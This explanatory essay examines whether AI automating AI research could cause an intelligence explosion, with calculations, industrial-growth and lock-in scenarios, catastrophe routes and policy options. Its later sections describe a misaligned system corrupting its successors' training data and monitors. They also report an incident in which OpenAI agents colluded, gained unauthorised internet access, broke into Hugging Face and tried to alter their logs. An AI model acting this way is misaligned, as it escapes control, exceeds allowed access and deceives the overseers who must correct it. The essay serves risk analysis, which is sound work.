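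The first separates software from training compute. Both make models more capable, but researchers directly improve only the software. Suppose that better software and more training compute each used to contribute two doublings of effective computing power a year, for a total of four. For the total to double to eight while training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to contribute six doublings, three times as many as before. If software had contributed four of six doublings, it would have to contribute ten of twelve, or 2.5 times as many. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

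The second step separates researchers from experiments. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, and only labour gets a boost, the uplift has to be the square of the increase in software progress. A 2.5-fold increase therefore needs about a 6-fold uplift. More generally, if labour has a weight *w*, the required uplift is

2.5^(1/*w*)

The table shows how much the answer depends on *w*.

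| Weight on labour (*w*) | Uplift for 2 times the software progress | For 2.5 times | For 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.67 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that progresses faster uses up the easy improvements sooner, so it needs more and more research effort to maintain its new pace. Suppose each year of software progress at the old pace makes the next year's progress take 50% more effort. After six months at 2.5 times the old pace, the company has made 1.25 years of progress instead of 0.5. It is 0.75 years ahead, so it needs 1.5^0.75, or 1.36, times as much effort as it otherwise would. If labour has a weight of one half and must make up the whole difference, the uplift must be 1.36², or about 1.8, times as large, which raises it from about 6 to more than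 11.

Cotra settles on an uplift of about 10, and stresses that it could be substantially more or less. An uplift of 10 is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people get in each other's way and have to explain things to one another.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The agreement between the two estimates is not very persuasive, because Cotra's calculation can give anything from about 3 to more than 15 under reasonable assumptions.

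The calculation is especially sensitive to the amount of compute used for experiments. If that compute rose above its earlier trend by the same factor as labour, as Tadepalli suggests, a 2.5-fold increase in software progress would need only a 2.5-fold uplift. Anthropic's computing bill was already growing fourfold a year, so extra chips for experiments are a serious alternative explanation to a tenfold uplift.

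The formula also assumes that extra labour can partly replace chips. If the two started out equally important and their elasticity of substitution were 0.5, research on a fixed number of chips could at most double, which rules out a 2.5-fold increase. If AI did cause most of Anthropic's acceleration without extra experiment compute, then chips must limit research less than this example assumes.

METR's findings surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The estimated tenfold uplift is much less certain than the finding that progress has sped up, but even the low end of the calculation would be a large gain for each researcher.

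### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on an index of AI capabilities would have to make research about 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at 9%.

Because these gains compound, a rise of ten points would make research 4 times as productive at 15% per point and 2.4 times as productive at 9%. AI would be a great help either way, but only the 15% gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

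The size of a speed-up therefore matters less than how much AI had to improve to produce it. If research became three times as productive while AI gained 13 points, productivity grew about 9% per point. If AI gained only 8 points, productivity grew about 15% per point. An uplift figure alone, such as 4 or 12, isn't enough to tell whether the loop is above the threshold.

Other calculations are more favourable to acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort and concluded that the loop would probably be above the threshold once AI did all the research. But companies were adding chips during the period studied, so the comparison may overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

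Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* falls between these two results, finding both rates of return above 1 in 49% of simulations. The three results differ partly because they describe different situations.

| Calculation | Date | How much of the research AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | 2025 | All of it | Probably above the threshold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | July 2026 | As much as it does now | Below it, with a gain of 9% per point instead of 15% |
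| Tadepalli | October 2026 | A growing share | Above it in 49% of simulations |

Eth and Davidson could be right about full automation even if Cunningham and colleagues are right about the present, because the feedback loop can get stronger as AI takes over more of the research.

All three calculations came before METR published its assessment in November. The gain per index point may be larger than 9% if AI was already responsible for most of a doubling at Anthropic, but 9% may still be about right if extra experiment compute explains much of that doubling. Repeating the calculation with Anthropic's internal data on uplift, index scores and experiment compute would help decide between these possibilities, but much of that data is not public.

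### How progress can double without becoming self-sustaining

A one-time improvement in tools can double the pace of research for a while, but the pace gradually falls back towards its old level as ideas get harder to find.

A lasting doubling is also possible below the threshold, as long as outside inputs keep growing. If the total strength of the feedback loops, *S*, stays constant and is below the threshold of 1, progress eventually settles at

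growth rate = *G* / (1 − *S*)

*G* is the contribution from growth in outside inputs, such as chips and human researchers. The loops multiply this contribution but can't replace it. The table shows what happens at different values of *S*.

| Total strength of the loops (*S*) | Long-run growth rate | If outside inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 × *G* | Each doubling takes 41% longer than the last |
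| 0.75 | 4 × *G* | Each doubling takes 19% longer than the last |
| 0.9 | 10 × *G* | Each doubling takes 7% longer than the last |

If AI strengthened the loops from 0.5 to 0.75, the long-run growth rate would double, as METR estimates Anthropic's has. But if the company then stopped adding chips and people, progress would slow. The closer *S* gets to 1, the more a small increase matters. Raising *S* from 0.75 to 0.9 would make progress another 2.5 times as fast, still without crossing the threshold.

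The published figures can't distinguish this from self-sustaining acceleration. METR compared the average rate over one year with the average over an earlier period, which doesn't show whether the rate was still rising at the end of that year. Anthropic's outside inputs also grew throughout.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for signs that progress would soon slow down and found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. This makes an early end to the speed-up less likely, but it doesn't show that the acceleration could continue on a fixed number of chips, and Anthropic redacted the details that would let outsiders judge.

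Cotra thinks a reasonable default is to expect AI to speed researchers up more and more as it improves. Self-reported uplift at Anthropic rose from about 4 in March to about 12 in October, which fits this expectation, although the two polls asked different questions about different models. But rising uplift doesn't by itself mean that progress is accelerating, because as ideas get harder to find, a company needs growing uplift just to keep improving its models at twice the old pace.

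## How far could the process reach, and how could it end in catastrophe?

If AI ran out of ways to improve its software, it could still design better chips and help build more of them. Both take longer than changing software, but they leave much more room for growth. The robots and factories involved could also transform the economy outside the AI companies.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

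In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops. AI can write better software, do the research of chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, or work with robots to mine materials, build factories and make more chips. They expect AI to take over the work in that order. Software comes first because it is entirely digital and AI companies know their own methods well, whereas chip engineers often pass their expertise from master to apprentice. Chip production comes last because it also needs advanced robots.

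| Loop | Main delay | Room for improvement | Chance of acceleration, together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | About a trillionfold | 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, and about a year to match the existing stock of chips | About a millionfold | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth | 90% |

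The chances are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. "Room for improvement" refers to effective compute, the computing power needed to get the same result with today's methods. Davidson and colleagues equate each thousandfold increase with a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so software alone might produce four more.

The trillionfold figure is very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues suppose that training the first human-level AI will take about 100,000 times as much computation as a person's brain uses to learn, so matching the brain's efficiency would bring a 100,000-fold gain. They then guess that software could become ten million times as efficient as the brain.

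The slower loops matter most if software progress stalls. AI might improve its software a thousandfold within months, then slow down, and accelerate again years later as robots build more chip factories. Davidson and colleagues think AI is very unlikely to go from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, as some earlier writers imagined, because it would need more computing power and time to train new models.

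### Robots that build robots

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the physical work. Binder assumes that AI can do any job a person can, at a competitive cost. The argument doesn't depend on new technology or recursive self-improvement (RSI).

Today a company has little reason to build more factories than it can staff. Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could make their own workers, they could put most of their output into growth. Suppose a group of factories has 100 machines and can make another 100 in a year, along with the mines and power stations to support them. If it keeps doubling every year, it will have 400 machines after two years and more than 100,000 after ten.

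To estimate how long a real economy would take to copy itself, Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other and what equipment they own. With the production methods of 2017, output could double about once a year. Even with construction delays, it would double in well under two years. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

The start would be slower because there are few robots and few machine tools for making them. Binder estimates that electricity production would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Cheap oil would run short soon, but minerals would not.

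Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also tentatively estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year with current physical technology. The most recent doubling took six years. They expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubles after every three, the first ten doublings in the number of robots take about 5.4 years instead of ten. Even before robots are good enough, AI might raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers through cameras and microphones and by organising companies better.

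Eventually, very small machines might double in number within days, as fruit flies can. The flies' growth rate is weak evidence about factories, because flies cannot make computer chips.

The biggest uncertainty in these estimates is whether AI will learn to do skilled physical work. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control that robots need. That is plausible, but robotics has so far improved more slowly than many other areas of AI. Chips could also be a bottleneck. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* thinks doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be hard, but doubts that this would prevent a fast expansion.

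One objection, in a note introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, is that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because the tables show what machines could produce but not whether voters would allow it. Binder replies that a ban in one place would move the factories elsewhere, since a country that allowed them would soon become much richer.

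### Goals that last for millions of years

Institutions have never kept their goals for very long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Rivals invade, leaders die, and new technology changes what people value. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that an institution staffed by AI could avoid these problems and pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The argument has three parts:

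- Storing the goals. Suppose each copy of a record has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption each year. A single copy has a 63% chance of corruption within a million years. With three copies, and a yearly check that replaces any copy that differs from the other two, the chance that two fail in the same year is only about three in a trillion. Over a million years, that adds up to about three in a million.
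- Pursuing the goals. An AI's goals might drift as it learns. The institution could restart an unchanged early version to judge important decisions, reset its workers regularly, or have many slightly different AIs vote.
- Defending the institution. It could keep copies of itself in many places and stop anyone else from building a rival.

The argument depends on people being able to give AI the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably, and on one institution having more military and economic power than everyone else combined. Having the copies vote removes random drift, but it would not help if every copy drifted the same way.

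Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storage and defence. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. They are more confident about a million years on Earth, because a society could stay stable that long by giving up progress altogether.

Finnveden and colleagues mainly discuss what is feasible rather than what people would choose. In *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called the idea one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, partly because no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues provide much of that detail, but they still make the large assumption that there is a single dominant institution.

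Fixed goals might protect basic rights or a ban on terrible weapons, or they might make one dictator's wishes permanent.

### Machines that spread between galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram and grow into a tree that makes more acorns, so they think a machine weighing 30 grams might be able to build copies of itself from an asteroid. Their plan works as follows:

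1. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the energy to mine the planet and launch more panels into orbit around the Sun. Each new batch powers further mining. They take the whole planet apart in 31 years.
2. The energy from the panels powers launchers that fire probes at between 50% and 99% of the speed of light.
3. Each probe slows down when it arrives, builds copies of itself and sends them to other stars in its new galaxy.

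If the probes used fusion rockets to slow down, launching them toward about 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the power from these panels. That figure assumes the machine weighs 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tonnes, like a design from 1980, the launches would take 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the age of a galaxy.

This plan doesn't require RSI either, although RSI might bring the technology sooner. A probe would be an extreme example of a subsystem, since it could still be acting billions of years after its maker had gone. But somebody would have to want results that far in the future to build one.

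Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the puzzle of why nobody has seen alien probes, since probes from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now if spreading is this easy. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) models the same puzzle more simply, using how often civilisations start to send probes, how fast the probes travel, and when the first ones left. We may have seen no probes because civilisations are extremely rare, or because something usually stops them from spreading.

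### Limits on how far plans can reach

Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and might find chaotic systems and other agents impossible to predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the thing being forecast after 20 days, and measurements 1,000 times as precise add only ten more days. A plan that reaches far ahead therefore can't depend on detailed forecasts, but it can still work if the system corrects course along the way. For this reason, Finnveden and colleagues' institution would keep judging new situations, and the probes would carry their own AI.

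Physical resources limit growth too. A 100,000-fold increase in chip production on Earth is only 17 doublings. Using all the Sun's energy would allow about 30 more, so yearly doubling would have to stop in less than 50 years. After that, a system has to spread through space to keep growing, and Ord notes that this growth is slow and cubic. If the frontier moves at a steady speed, a region that has been growing for 1,000 years needs another 260 years to double in volume.

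Competition could also prevent anyone from locking in a particular future. If several powers survive, each has to spend resources on defence, and one that refuses to change may lose to one that adapts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals might jointly build AI to enforce a compromise. But the rivals would have to be sure what its goals were, and they might have to trust copies too far away to correct quickly, since light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

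### Progress outruns testing and oversight

A catastrophe could happen long before AI reached any of these limits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes several nearer dangers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote the paper, as did researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

A company can usually study what goes wrong with one model before it releases a much more powerful one. If progress became ten times as fast, AI would advance as much during a six-month study as it would in five years at today's pace. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful ones. If people do less of the research, they may also lose the expertise they need to find faults.

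Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that the efficiency of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. On these assumptions, nine doublings take 17 months.

This calculation is weak as a forecast. It uses estimates from past research in which doubling the number of researchers made progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas doubling usually less than doubles the pace because extra researchers get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that growth in computing power may have inflated the estimates. In two of the three research areas they use, the margin of error is wide enough that progress might slow down instead.

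### A misaligned system shapes its successors

A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If it writes the training data, tests and monitoring programs for the next model, it could pass on those goals and hide the evidence. Ord warns that a single such system could corrupt every later one. A model might also pass on unwanted traits by accident, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.

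An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows how agents can escape controls. As Chan and colleagues describe it, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking cybersecurity tests that they were supposed to complete separately. They coordinated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

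The incident is good evidence that agents can get past containment and try to hide what they did. It is weaker evidence that they would corrupt a successor, because OpenAI had given them the tests and nobody has shown that the agents had aims beyond passing those tests. More capable systems with such aims might keep running outside their developers' computers and work against people. Chan and colleagues warn that, at worst, this could lead to human extinction.

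### One developer or state gains a decisive lead

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If both start making progress ten times as fast, the three-month gap would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The leader might use this advantage to break into its rivals' computers or design better weapons, and a rival that expected this might attack first.

Who gains power depends on which loop drives the growth. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would favour whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. An expansion of chip factories would involve many more countries and might favour those that can build quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia. The lead could still be large, since Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a country that starts two years before another would produce four times as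 much.

A small group could also take power within a country. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some influence. Binder compares a fully automated state to one that is funded by oil and can ignore its people. If its rulers could give AI lasting goals, their power might not end when they died.

### Dangerous uses arrive before defences

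Faster research can help attackers more than defenders, even if both use the same model. For example, AI might help someone design a virus and help others design a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, transport it and give it to each person.

The difference may be smaller in cybersecurity, where AI can find a flaw and write the repair, though companies may still take time to approve and install it. The order of discoveries also matters, since a model that can help make biological weapons might arrive before developers have good safeguards against misuse.

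### What each route requires

| Route to catastrophe | Does it need self-sustaining acceleration? | Does the AI need long-term aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress outruns testing and oversight | No, a large constant speed-up is enough | No |
| A misaligned system shapes its successors | No, but it needs people to miss the problem | Yes if it does so on purpose, no if a flaw passes on by accident |
| One developer or state gains a decisive lead | Not always, but rivals have more time to catch up without it | No, the people in charge can supply the aims |
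| Dangerous uses arrive before defences | No | No |

If progress turned out to slow down without more chips, some of these dangers would therefore become smaller, but none would disappear.

### The case for building self-improving AI

Faster progress could bring medical cures years or decades earlier, saving people who would otherwise have died waiting for them. Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation, everyone in the world could live as well as a wealthy American does now. AI could also speed up safety research and help people respond to new threats. Developers often add that if they stopped, a less careful rival would take the lead.

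Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the dangers might be manageable. AI may surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it surpasses them in general, which would give society more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation would slow the effects, and new capabilities might spread quickly enough to keep one group from dominating.

The benefits are a strong reason to want AI progress, but they do less to justify hurrying. Many of them would still arrive at today's pace, whereas nobody could reverse extinction, and rule by one group might last for a very long time. The argument about rivals is a good reason not to stop alone and an equally good reason to seek limits that bind everyone.

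### Thresholds, pauses and bans

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI progress becomes twice as fast, but whether the company has reached it is disputed. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was still below the threshold, while METR later estimated about a twofold speed-up. METR's estimate is too uncertain to settle the dispute, which also depends on whether the threshold counts the whole speed-up or only the part that AI caused.

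Companies can also slow down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and other companies have not stopped. The delay may still be useful if Anthropic uses it to fix serious problems.

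Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

A ban on RSI would need a precise definition. A broad definition would cover engineers who use a coding agent to improve the next model, which every leading company now does. A ban on full automation would be easy to evade if a company could comply by having someone approve each step without reading it. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson addresses how to distinguish RSI from routine AI development and how to decide which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

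Other rules could target the dangers more directly. Ord mentions capping how much capabilities may rise in a month and requiring pauses when they reach certain levels. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much of their research AI does, let outsiders test models before the companies use them internally, and run some automated research on isolated networks. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow down every company except its favourite.

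A limit in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to verify an international agreement. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or run AI research. Inspectors would have to find out how the chips were being used without learning the company's secrets.
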